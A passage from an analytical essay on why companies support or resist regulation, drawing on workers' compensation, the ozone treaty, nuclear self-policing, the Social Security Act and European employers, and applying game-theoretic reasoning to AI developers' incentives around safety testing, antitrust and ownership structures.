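Employers needed legislation to make this exchange binding. Courts refused to enforce private contracts, made before an accident, in which a worker gave up his right to sue, and 28 states had put the same rule into statute. A company that set up its own fund would therefore have paid injured workers who had no legal claim, while those with strong cases could still have sued it.

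| Group | What it gained | What it paid or gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-union workers | Accident benefits, as a share of payroll, rose by 75% to 200% | The right to sue, and some of their wages |
| Union workers | The same rise in benefits | The right to sue, with little or no loss of wages |
| Employers | Predictable costs and fewer lawsuits | Higher insurance premiums, which many recovered through lower wages |
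| Insurers | $114 million a year in new premiums by 1920 | About $41.5 million in lost liability premiums |

The effect on wages explains how both sides could gain. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about 1.72 cents for every extra cent of expected benefits. Insuring that cent cost an employer about 1.67 cents, so coal companies seem to have recovered the whole expense. Lumber workers lost between 0.69 and 1.04 cents, depending on the statistical method, and union workers in the building trades had no measurable loss.

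Workers who paid through their wages could still be better off, because insurers had been reluctant to sell them much accident cover, leaving them to rely on savings. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a worker who moved from Virginia, which still had the old system, to Maryland, which had the new one, could have cut his precautionary saving by an amount equal to 18% to 25% of the average household's savings.

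Aldrich doubted that employers or unions could have known how far wages would adjust. But at least one employer in Washington told a newspaper in 1911 that a proposed contribution of 2 cents would eventually come out of wages. This doesn't show that employers in general expected it, and the growing cost and uncertainty of lawsuits are a safer explanation for their support.

The laws clearly improved compensation, but their effect on safety was mixed. One study found fewer deaths from machinery, while coal mines had about 28% more fatal accidents under workers' compensation. Fishback and Kantor think miners worked faster and took more risks once they were sure of compensation, and supervisors couldn't easily watch men deep underground. Aldrich replied that metal mines must have been just as hard to supervise, and deaths there fell. He suggested that insurers may have charged small coal mines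 too little for a bad safety record.

Employers who accepted the principle of compensating injured workers still fought over the amount. *The Battles over Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes an Alabama bill of 1919 that would have paid injured workers 60% of their earnings, up to $17.50 a week. Employers got this reduced to 50% and $12. Across the country, employers in dangerous industries held benefits down, unlike the German steelmakers Mares studied. Her theory would predict this difference, because American insurers charged each industry roughly according to its accident record, so dangerous industries paid for higher benefits themselves, without a subsidy from safer ones.

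It is also unclear whether employers preferred the new laws to the courts' old liability rules or only to the rules courts had since adopted. Wisconsin employers paid injured workers about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents under workers' compensation in 1913. Many would probably have chosen the liability rules of 1900 over both alternatives. By 1911 they could no longer count on those rules, so they supported the new laws partly out of a real interest in certainty and partly to accommodate a legal trend they disliked.

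### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont fought regulation, but the United States banned CFCs in aerosols. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for aerosols. The ban also left US producers with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

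In 1986, a year after scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont announced its support for international limits. This broke the industry's united front, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had good commercial reasons. It expected chemical substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and few companies had the expertise to make them. Customers had no reason to pay that much while cheap CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

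DuPont also wanted the same rules to apply to European producers, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would give them no advantage. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs and restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

Patent records suggest that DuPont and its competitors still had to develop substitutes in 1987, contrary to the common account that they had them ready and needed only a law to sell them. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted US patents that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. There were few before 1987, and the number rose gradually afterwards. Compared with similar industrial chemicals, patents on the substitutes increased by about 400%, or by 135% under an alternative method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon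 as governments signed, but Dugoua found no such spike. By Falkner's account, DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but later stopped funding the work. It had a head start over smaller producers but still had a good deal of research to do.

DuPont supported the treaty partly because its managers expected stricter American rules if the industry did nothing. They wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. But in 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable. A wish to avoid stricter rules probably doesn't fully explain that request. By then DuPont was investing heavily in substitutes and had more to lose from delay, so the treaty had helped to give it a commercial reason to support the treaty.

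DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from increasingly scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, the transitional substitutes DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics manufacturers, which bought DuPont's most profitable remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their products to need no cleaning. A company's support for a law depends on the gains it expects, and those expectations can be wrong.

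### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged public confidence in every American nuclear plant, however well its owner ran it. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the industry's response *Hostages of Each Other*.

By the end of 1979, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, to evaluate each plant, and chief executives learn one another's results at private meetings. The industry's mutual insurer takes the results into account when it sets premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also required the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers.

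Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years without persuading its owner to make changes. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the top executives left the following year. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, even though both INPO and the regulator had been evaluating the plant.

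The case shows that companies will pay to police one another when they share a reputation. It is weaker evidence that they want binding law, since the industry also hoped that INPO would limit new federal rules. Nuclear operators could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can. Most were regional monopolies, so they could share methods without losing customers, and state regulators usually let them recover safety costs through electricity bills.

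### Two companies in a race

Competition can prevent companies from taking precautions that would benefit all of them. Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and each can either run thorough safety tests or skip them to release sooner. The payoffs below are invented and represent long-term profits, including what both would lose if an accident turned the public against AI.

| | B tests | B skips |
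|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| **A skips** | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B tests, A earns 70 by skipping and 60 by testing. If B skips, A earns 40 by skipping and 20 by testing. Skipping is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it earns more whatever the rival does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 60 each if both had tested.

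Now suppose a law imposes a fine of 25 for skipping. A company that skips earns 45 if its rival tests and 15 if its rival skips. Testing earns 60 and 20 in the same two cases, so it becomes dominant. Both companies test and neither pays the fine. Each earns 20 more than it would without the law, so u(L) is +20 and their support is genuine, even if they care only about money.

The fine must be above 20 to guarantee this result. With a fine of 15, a company does better by testing if it expects its rival to test (60 against 55), but better by skipping if it expects its rival to skip (25 against 20). The outcome then depends on whether the companies trust each other to test.

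A leader that expects to win without rules may not want the law. If A is so far ahead that it would earn 65 when both companies skip, a law that brings it 60 leaves it 5 worse off. B still gains 20 and supports the law, so in this example the company that talks most about safety may simply be the one that is behind.

The result also fails if the law doesn't cover a rival. Suppose B operates abroad and skips testing whether or not A tests. The fine makes A test, because A earns 20 by testing and 15 by skipping, but A would have earned 40 without the law. A would be right to oppose a rule that it would have welcomed if B had to obey it too.

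Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected fine is 12.5, and the companies have to rely on trust again. If they catch only three in ten, the expected fine is 7.5, and each company again does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Both then skip and earn 32.5 on average, less than they would earn with no law.

These conditions are hard to meet in AI. Several developers may each believe they are about to win, and a law that seems fair to a company in third place can look like a handicap to the leader. State and federal laws can control what foreign developers sell to Americans, but they have much less control over how those developers train their models or what they sell elsewhere. Testing is also hard to verify, because a company can run many easy tests and publish an impressive report. A rule that requires testing but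 gives no one the power to check the results may mostly burden the companies that take it seriously.

A transparency law lets a developer write its own safety plan, so the company keeps much of what Mares calls control. A large developer with an established safety team could accept the cost of such a law more easily than a regulator's power to refuse a release. The older cases also suggest that if lawmakers required insurance against AI disasters, developers with the riskiest models would want flat premiums, while more careful developers would want premiums based on their records.

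Developers that face lawsuits in many states might also accept fixed duties in exchange for protection from some of those suits. Workers' compensation is a good precedent only if the people AI harms would receive more than they could expect from the courts, as injured workers did. Even a well-enforced rule may keep out new companies that can't afford to comply, so u(L) can be positive for reasons that have little to do with safety.

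### Antitrust law and cooperation

AI companies might try to escape the race by agreeing with each other to test more or release models more slowly. But an agreement to delay products could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, alleging that public support by company leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to act on this view, not just that they shared it. Still, the prospect of such a suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks with rivals.

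Amodei, who has publicly supported pacing AI development, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle which discussions antitrust law allows. Falkner describes, for example, how CFC producers pooled toxicity testing of possible substitutes while still competing to sell them.

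A waiver would do less than a binding law. In the race with no fine, the companies could meet and promise to test, but each would still gain 10 by skipping while the other tested, so both could break the promise. Talks could lead both to test if skipping already carried a penalty between 10 and 20, such as a loss of customers, because each company would then want to test if it trusted the other to test. A broad waiver could also let companies agree on prices or hold back useful products in the name of safety.

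Asking for a law is legally safer than making a private agreement, because US courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. So a company that wants everyone to slow down but fears antitrust suits has an honest reason to seek legislation. A company that only wants an excuse for inaction can cite the same fear, so it is fair to ask whether a company that cites it also supports a law that would remove the antitrust risk.

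### Investors and ownership structures

Some critics think investors force even safety-minded companies to maximise profits. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and few investors and cloud companies can supply that much money or computing power. They expect a return, and a developer that gives up too much revenue for safety may lose their support to a less careful rival. On this view, the developer's leaders will end up resisting regulation whatever they believe.

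OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the usual example. The non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not keep the company running without staff and computing power. The dispute shows how much power investors and staff had, but it was not about a law, so it does not show how they would have used that power over regulation.

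Investors have the strongest case against a company restraining itself alone. An investor in one of the two racing companies would object if that company alone tested and earned 20, but should welcome a law requiring both to test that raised its earnings from 40 to 60. An investor with equal shares in both would have even less reason to object, because their combined earnings would rise from 80 to 120. Investors have better reasons to resist such a law when they own part of the leading company, or when the law doesn't cover a strong competitor.

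Investors also have less power over a company when many of them want to buy its shares. The founders can then choose backers who accept their views and give them little control. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos shows that a company with outside investors can limit the sale of a valuable model. But the restriction may also have protected the company's reputation and reduced its legal risk, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic put safety ahead of profit.

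Special ownership structures mainly change what directors are allowed to do. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. The law protects directors who choose to give up profit for the public good much more than it pushes reluctant directors to make that choice. Anthropic's trust goes further by choosing most of the directors, but the company said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

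Such structures matter most when a law would cost the company little. The leader that loses 5 in the race could support the law if its directors were free to weigh public safety and thought the benefit justified the loss. A loss of 20 to a foreign rival would be harder to accept, because the company might then struggle to pay for its next model, and a charter or trust would not replace the lost money.

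Freedom from investor pressure doesn't make a company favour regulation either. Zuckerberg can overrule Meta's other shareholders, yet the company has promised money to its own political committees.

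## Support given to avoid a stricter law

In strategic accommodation, a company supports a law it dislikes because it fears a stricter one. In public, it acts much like a sincere supporter. It sends witnesses to hearings, praises the law's aims and offers amendments.

The US Social Security Act of 1935 is the most disputed example. Historians know a great deal about how Congress came to pass it but still disagree about whether its business supporters actually wanted it.

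### Employers and the Social Security Act

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935, during the Great Depression. It created a national system of old-age insurance and pressed the states to run unemployment insurance. It also gave them federal money for pensions for the poor and aid for children in need. A payroll tax, split equally between employers and workers, financed old-age insurance. The tax started at 2% of wages and was due to reach 6% by the late 1940s. The Committee on Economic Security, a group of cabinet members whose staff Edwin Witte directed, had drafted the bill.

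Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak sat on the committee's advisory council and backed the Act, but he thought only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it, as Hacker and Pierson report. He also thought Roosevelt was lucky to find even five employers to join the council.

The best-known business supporters had recently wanted much less. In 1931 Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, told Congress that industry should deal with its own welfare problems, because government could simply vote money and so had no economic restraint. Folsom told a Senate hearing that year that he was "very much opposed to governmental unemployment insurance" (quoted in Münnich), although he thought employers had to do something instead.

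The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) opposed the bill from the start. The Chamber of Commerce at first tried to negotiate. Its president, Henry Harriman, believed that some law was inevitable and that business should try to make it acceptable. In May 1935 the Chamber rejected his approach and passed resolutions against the bill and much of the rest of Roosevelt's programme.

Robert Lund, the NAM's chairman, told a private meeting in October 1934 that almost all the businessmen advising the Commerce Department thought they should oppose unemployment insurance. Yet he said, "Their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in." Lund wanted employers to fight openly, so he may have exaggerated how many secretly agreed with him. But he was speaking to allies and asked them not to repeat his remarks, so the remarks are better evidence than public testimony.

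Even opponents were careful in public. Witte noticed that business witnesses would endorse the idea of social security, then attack the details and ask Congress to delay the bill or split it up. A publishers' representative presented the Senate with an informal survey of 24 industries, which found that industry supported the bill's aims but wanted "very, very slow action". Swenson cites this survey as a sign of wide business support, while Hacker and Pierson cite it as a sign of opposition. Because the bill was popular and the audience was a Senate committee, the request for delay is probably better evidence of industry's position than the praise.

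### What the supporters asked for

The five employers on the advisory council wanted both workers and employers to contribute to unemployment insurance. They also backed a plan to finance it through federal subsidies, which might have given Washington more control over the states. The Committee on Economic Security rejected both ideas. It had done most of its work before the council first met in November 1934, and the council became so frustrated that it issued its own report against the committee's wishes.

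A larger group of companies supported the Clark amendment, which would have exempted employers with their own pension plans from old-age insurance. An insurance firm, Towers, Perrin, Forster & Crosby, did most of the lobbying, and the amendment's supporters listed more than 100 employers said to favour it, including Gulf Oil and the Borden Company. The Senate adopted the amendment but gave way when Roosevelt and the House negotiators refused to accept it. The amendment could have badly damaged the public scheme, because companies with young workforces had the most to gain from leaving, and the government would have kept the workers who were most expensive to insure. Many employers later lost interest in opting out when they realised how closely the government would have to regulate the exempted plans.

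The Clark amendment is limited evidence of the companies' motives. A company that disliked the Act but couldn't stop it would want an exemption, and so would a company that wanted its competitors to pay a tax that it escaped. To distinguish these motives, we would need to know whether the companies preferred the Act with the exemption to no Act at all.

The subsidy plan is harder to explain as accommodation. An employer that only wanted the weakest law should have preferred to leave unemployment insurance to the states, which competed for its investment. But national employers could gain from a uniform rule that also covered their rivals in the cheapest states. Hacker and Pierson cite the plan's defeat as evidence that business was weak. They are probably right, but employers with little influence could still have sincerely supported the plan.

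### Swenson's argument

In Swenson's account, some companies in the 1920s paid higher wages and offered benefits to attract good workers. When demand collapsed in the Depression, competitors that paid less and offered no benefits could undercut them. A compulsory tax would help the more generous companies by imposing a cost on rivals that had been paying nothing for benefits.

Suppose one company spends $4 on pensions for every $100 of wages, while its competitor spends nothing. The Act initially takes $1 per $100 of wages from each employer. If the first company can cut its own plan by the same amount, its cost stays at $4 while its competitor's rises to $1, so the gap falls from $4 to $3. At the planned later rate of $3 per $100, the gap would fall to $1. But if the company can't cut its own plan, its cost rises with its competitor's and the gap stays at $4. Swenson's argument therefore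 holds only if employers expected that they could replace part of their own benefits with public ones.

Swenson's next premise is that reformers understood these interests. *Arranged Alliance* presents evidence that New Deal politicians expected business to join an alliance with popular interests after the law passed, and that they tried to arrange one. These politicians had seen employers accept other regulations once those were in force. In Swenson's view, the few businessmen who spoke up in 1935, whom he called the tip of a submerged iceberg, mattered because they showed reformers what many others would eventually accept.

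The last premise is that employers later came to support the Act. A NAM representative testified for amendments in 1939 that made old-age benefits more generous and started payments earlier. In the 1940s the Chamber called for the programme to cover more people. Swenson concludes that reformers could act with some confidence because the Act served real business interests. He accepts that most employers opposed it in 1935 and that the pressure for reform came from voters and popular movements.

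Hacker and Pierson doubt each step. Outside the railways, which expected a separate federal scheme, company pension plans covered no more than about 5% of the civilian workforce. Most guaranteed nothing, and employers could usually withdraw a pension at will. Few companies therefore had generous plans for competitors to undercut. The Act also took away some of the control that made company pensions useful to employers, such as the power to require long service or keep out unions.

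There is little evidence about what the reformers were thinking. Witte warned that violent opposition from employers or workers would probably cause trouble later, but in the same statement he thought Congress would probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not". He also recalled that the Committee on Economic Security paid little attention to how the new scheme would fit with private pensions, which would be odd if its members were trying to win over the companies that provided them.

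Swenson's argument gets better support from J. Douglas Brown, who helped write the old-age insurance plan. Brown said that the employers on the advisory council had encouraged hesitant members of the committee to go ahead. Hacker and Pierson reply that these members also feared the cost of tax-funded pensions for the poor, which contributory insurance would gradually replace. Both reasons may have mattered. Encouragement from five employers could reassure a nervous cabinet member even if it was little evidence of what other American businesses thought.

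### Why business lost influence in the Depression

Hacker and Pierson attribute the Act to a fall in business power, which they divide into two kinds. Structural power is the influence a company has because governments depend on its investment. It requires no lobbying, since a governor who expects a tax to drive factories away may never propose it. Instrumental power comes from deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating and helping to draft bills.

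Structural power is greatest when a company can easily move its investment elsewhere, so business usually has more of it over a state government than over a national one. It matters only when a policy threatens profits, and it can't determine the details of a law. The fear of losing investment may persuade legislators to drop a proposal, but a company that wants a particular exemption still has to ask for it.

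The states made nearly all American social policy before the Depression, and they did very little that threatened employers. By 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, which let each county decide whether to take part, and about 1,000 people nationwide received a pension. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, but only one of them, Massachusetts, was in the industrial Midwest or Northeast, and it relied on publicity for enforcement. The states were more active in other fields. Between 1902 and 1927 state and local spending on schools and roads rose about ninefold, without adjusting for inflation, while the share of spending that went to public welfare fell from 3.3% to 1.9%.

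Hacker and Pierson admit that this kind of indirect influence is difficult to prove, and business power wasn't the only obstacle. Courts struck down some social laws, and the unions of the American Federation of Labor usually opposed minimum wages too. But reformers also spent years trying to negotiate agreements between states, which was almost hopeless. Their effort made sense only if each state was afraid of losing business by acting alone.

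The Depression reduced both kinds of power. Investment had already collapsed, so threatening to withhold it had less effect. Once Congress acted, a company could no longer escape the law by moving to another state. In 1932 the Democrats won the House by 311 seats to 116, and they gained more seats in 1934. The Townsend movement was also demanding $200 a month for retired people over 60, which made the administration's plan look moderate. Swenson cites the sociologists William Domhoff and Michael Webber, who criticize this "Townsend scare" argument.

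Employers then had to rely more on instrumental power, and some still had a lot of it. Southern employers wanted low wages and local control, and Southern Democrats held senior positions on congressional committees. Partly for administrative reasons, Congress removed farm and domestic workers from social insurance, which excluded about three-fifths of Black Americans. Employers also kept some structural power. Treasury officials worried about alarming business, and the administration phased in the payroll taxes over three years.

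The theory suggests that an AI developer's threat to leave should worry a state more than it worries Congress. But if a state law covers every model offered to the state's residents, the developer gains less by moving, so it has more reason to lobby over the law's details.

Hacker and Pierson also interpret the later support differently. They think business backed the 1939 amendments mainly to shrink the programme's large reserve fund, which conservatives feared would pay for higher benefits or give the government control over private finance. After the war, the Chamber proposed covering all old people immediately with a small minimum benefit and abolishing the reserve. It presented this as wider coverage but wanted to contain a programme it called a "dangerous and swelling stream".

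### Swenson's rejoinder and the missing evidence

Swenson returned to the dispute in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), which also compares the United States with Sweden. He asks how Democrats who depended on capitalists for money could pass such large reforms without a strong labour movement like those in Europe. His best point, as Münnich summarises it, is that the small group of supportive employers was already promoting unemployment insurance in 1931, while the Republican Herbert Hoover was still president, and that some of them risked being seen as radicals by other businessmen.

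Support that comes before a threat is hard to explain as accommodation. But the 1931 testimony doesn't show these employers asking for the law that Congress later passed. Folsom opposed government insurance, and Swope's plan placed the main responsibility on industry. There was also already some threat of legislation, because a Senate committee was investigating unemployment insurance. By 1934, Folsom told a House committee that compulsory unemployment reserves would make employers do more to keep employment steady. His views had changed, but the economy and the chance of a federal law had also changed.

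Münnich found another problem with Swenson's explanation. The companies in a plan that Folsom supervised in Rochester, New York, had between 48 and 13,000 employees and worked in industries as different as chemicals and textiles. Carmakers used the high-wage strategy that should have made the Act attractive, but they weren't among its supporters. The supporters did share the 1920s ideas about economic stability that Münnich emphasises. Perhaps competition gave many companies a reason to want the Act, but only those with such ideas recognised that reason.

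Münnich agrees with Hacker and Pierson that more historical material won't settle the dispute. That is true of speeches and hearings, but some private records could help. Board minutes from before the 1932 election would support Swenson if they showed that a company sought a compulsory tax to burden competitors. Drafts in which reformers changed the bill to suit named companies would also support him. Minutes showing that a company rejected any federal law in 1931 and accepted one only as its passage became likely would support Hacker and Pierson.

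The Supreme Court's review of the Act offers another possible test of why companies supported it. Until the Court upheld the Act in May 1937, employers had a real chance of escaping the new taxes. A company that wanted its rivals to pay should have hoped the Act would survive, while one that supported it only to avoid a stricter law should have hoped the Court would strike it down. Letters between executives and their lawyers from those months would be especially useful, because Congress had already passed the Act and the executives no longer needed to impress its members.

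On the present evidence, Hacker and Pierson better explain what most employers wanted and why the Act passed. Swenson may still be right about the minority of employers with expensive benefits, but those employers could have sincerely wanted the Act without affecting whether Congress passed it.

### Dutch and German employers

Historians seldom have the private records that would settle such a dispute, but the main Dutch employer associations opened theirs. *Explaining Employer Support for Welfare State Development in The Netherlands* (Oude Nijhuis, 2019) uses the internal records of the largest association, founded in 1901, and of the bodies that succeeded it in 1945 and 1967, including discussions by governing boards and social policy committees. It covers social insurance from the start of the twentieth century until about 1970.

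The Netherlands is a good place to look for genuine support. According to theories like Mares's, employers should value social insurance most in economies like the Dutch one, where companies rely on workers with specialised skills. The large national associations were also closely involved in making policy, so their leaders were well placed to notice any benefits to their members.

Oude Nijhuis looked at the reasons employers gave one another in private, and at whether they proposed reforms themselves or only agreed to them once a government or parliamentary majority was in favour. He found no evidence that employers' associations supported social insurance because they expected to benefit from it economically. When they did support an expansion, they generally did so to prevent a more expensive alternative.

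Dutch social insurance grew quickly while the government held down wages, from 1946 until the mid-1960s. The unions began offering to pay for better insurance out of the money available for wage increases only after that policy had broken down. This timing counts against the argument, made by some scholars, that employers accepted a larger welfare state in return for union restraint on wages. The unions' offers made it easier for employers to agree to better insurance, but employers did not always do so.

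The study pays less attention to the Catholic and Protestant employer associations, and an association's records can hide disagreement among its members, as Swenson argued about Medicare. The timing test can also misjudge sincere supporters as insincere, because a company may not state its view until a government asks. The private discussions make up for much of this weakness, because an employer who might praise a reform in public to get a seat at the negotiations had less reason to mislead his own committee.

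Employers who expect to lose have good reason to look more supportive than they are. This incentive to mislead is a theme in the work of the political scientist Thomas Paster, whom Oude Nijhuis cites. Paster's *The Role of Business in the Development of the Welfare State* traces German employers' support to fear of worse outcomes. Studying one country avoids some of the problems of comparing several, but unions, parties and industry all changed during that century, so it is hard to isolate the effect of political threats.

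Henry Axel Bueck, who led the Central Association of German Industrialists when Germany introduced the first national social insurance system in the 1880s, fits this account less well. According to Swenson's *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too* (2004), Bueck correctly predicted that insurance would not turn workers away from socialism, yet he supported the laws then and for the next two decades. He later called them a work of civilisation. Calming the workers therefore can't have been his main reason, though he may still have feared a more expensive law. He may also have backed the laws because, according to Mares's evidence, German steelmakers wanted other industries to share the cost of their accidents.

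### How to recognise accommodation

If a company supports a law only because it fears a stricter one, its behaviour should change as the threat of the stricter law grows or fades. The table compares this with what a genuine supporter would do.

| Accommodating company | Evidence from Social Security | Genuine supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Its support rises as a stricter law becomes more likely | Folsom opposed government unemployment insurance in 1931 and later backed the Act | May support the law before any serious threat appears |
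| It prefers the mildest bill that can satisfy the demand for action | Harriman wanted an acceptable version of a law he thought inevitable | Accepts some costly duties that it could have avoided |
| It asks for exemptions and delay | More than 100 companies reportedly backed the Clark amendment | May ask for changes, but not ones that defeat the law's purpose |
| Its support fades with the threat | The Chamber tried to limit the programme when politics seemed more favourable | Defends the law when opponents could weaken it |

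No row is decisive by itself. A genuine supporter may speak up late because it has only just understood the problem, or ask for a delay because it needs time to comply. The evidence is much stronger when several signs appear together and change with the company's political prospects. Readers can judge AI companies' response to the federal bills of 2026 in the same way.

A company chooses among the laws it thinks can pass, so the mildest viable bill may still be demanding. It may also misjudge the chance of a stricter law, and either fight a mild bill it should have accepted or help pass a law it could have defeated. Witte used this uncertainty on politicians as well. When senators hesitated over old-age insurance, he told them that the likely alternative was worse and said little about the plan's merits.

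One company's accommodation can also push others to follow. Suppose several companies value a mild law at −20 and a strict one at −100, as in the earlier example. Each then backs the mild law only if the chance of the strict one is above 0.2. That chance is 0.15 when they all oppose any law, but if two large companies testify that the problem is real and the government must act, they may raise it to 0.25. The others then have reason to support the mild law, although they would all have preferred that every company keep opposing any law. Lund had a similar worry when he complained of businessmen meeting reformers halfway.

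### How accommodated laws last

A law that companies accepted reluctantly can survive after they recover their influence. American business regained much of its power after 1938, when Congress became more conservative, but Social Security remained. In a 1939 poll by the magazine *Fortune*, only 17.3% of business executives wanted to repeal it, while 24.3% wanted to keep it as it was and most wanted to change it. By 1950 business organised little opposition to covering more workers or raising benefits to match wartime inflation.

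Many employers had rebuilt their pension plans around the public one. In a hypothetical case, a company that had promised a worker $50 a month could count a $20 public pension towards that amount and pay only $30. This was a good bargain, because the first generations of pensioners received far more than they and their employers had paid in. Every increase in public benefits reduced what the company owed, and wider coverage made more of its competitors share the cost. New tax rules in 1942, wartime wage controls and union demands encouraged many more companies to set up such plans.

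By then some employers genuinely preferred the law to no law, even if they had opposed it in 1935. Hacker and Pierson call this policy feedback, meaning that a law changes the interests and political strategies of the people under it. Legislators therefore have a practical reason to accept reluctant support, since a company that has reorganised around a law may become one of its more reliable defenders.

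Even when businesses come to support a law after it passes, their support can depend on the threat of a stricter one. Most business representatives opposed Wisconsin's unemployment insurance law, the only one in operation before the federal Act was close to passing. Employers there soon became keen supporters, but they were relieved to have avoided the more expensive schemes that neighbouring states were considering.

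Adaptation also takes time, and a law can be weakened before it has many defenders. In the 1940s business supported a freeze on the payroll tax, which helped keep old-age benefits very low. Opponents might have reduced the programme permanently if they could have acted quickly, but the American system makes repeal difficult, and the public had become attached to Social Security. Folsom later said Republicans and business leaders who attacked it after twenty years would have faced "a terrific amount of opposition", and not only from older people.

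## Alliances between companies, workers and campaigners

Some employers have worked with unions for a law that both wanted, against other employers who would have to pay for it. This differs from accommodation, when a company gives in to its opponents over a law.

A cross-class alliance exists when at least one employer and one workers' organisation back the same proposal, both prefer it to no law (u(L) > 0 in the earlier notation), and both expect to gain something that a third party opposes or pays for. A company and a campaign group can form an alliance under the same conditions.

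In a bargain between opponents, at least one side would prefer no law and is only accommodating the other, even if they hold a joint press conference. Workers and campaigners have no say over the terms of a coalition made up only of companies, as when CFC producers pooled their toxicity tests.

*Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (Korpi, 2006) discusses a related distinction that Mares drew. In a prestrategic alliance, unions and employers both back their first choice. In a strategic alliance, one of them settles for its second choice, which it may still prefer to no law. Scholars disagree about whether Swedish employers settled for their second choice.

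### Swenson's account of Sweden

*Capitalists against Markets* (2002) gives the fullest version of Swenson's Swedish case, which starts with competition for workers. Engineering companies sold abroad at prices they couldn't control. Construction companies faced no foreign competition and could pass higher wages on to customers, so they could outbid the exporters for labour. During a building strike in 1933 and 1934, the new Social Democratic government took the exporters' side, in Swenson's view, and helped to hold down construction workers' pay.

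Exporters backed central bargaining to stop this bidding. The Swedish Employers' Confederation (SAF) could enforce a national agreement by fining members that broke it and supporting the others from a common fund during strikes and lockouts. LO, the confederation of manual workers' unions, wanted to raise the lowest wages and was willing to hold down its best-paid members' wages to do it. Both confederations gained at the expense of highly paid workers and of the employers who would have paid them more.

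*Conflict or Cross-Class Alliance?* (2017) describes a labour shortage across north-western Europe after the Second World War. Wage restraint made the shortage worse for profitable Swedish companies, which were willing to pay more to fill their jobs. Many offered company pensions, sick pay or housing instead.

Suppose three companies each want 1,000 workers, but only 2,700 are available. One offers a pension that costs 5% of wages and fills all its jobs, so the other two copy it. All three now pay 5% more, and they are still 300 workers short between them. Each would like the others to drop the pension, but a company that dropped it alone would lose workers to the other two.

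Compulsory public insurance ends this competition because every employer pays for the same benefit and none can use it to recruit. SAF therefore had a reason to accept public insurance alongside LO, even though a single company might have preferred to keep its own pension while its rivals dropped theirs. Swenson found that Swedish employers generally preferred legislation to none, except in the case of the supplementary pension law of 1959.

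### Korpi's reply

Korpi defends the power-resources approach, which explains social policy by the relative power of workers and owners. Owners' main resource is wealth, which a few people can hold in large amounts. Workers rely on their labour, which is spread among millions, so they need unions and parties to use it collectively. On this view, employers seldom start a campaign for public insurance, but they may settle for it once labour is strong enough to block the alternatives they prefer.

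Korpi divides the participants in a reform into protagonists, who put it on the agenda; consenters, who accept it later; and antagonists, who oppose it to the end. He notes that Mares and Swenson both concluded that employers rarely initiated reform. He also accuses Swenson of circular reasoning for inferring from Swedish employers' consent that they wanted reform, then using this preference to explain why Sweden had more reform than the United States.

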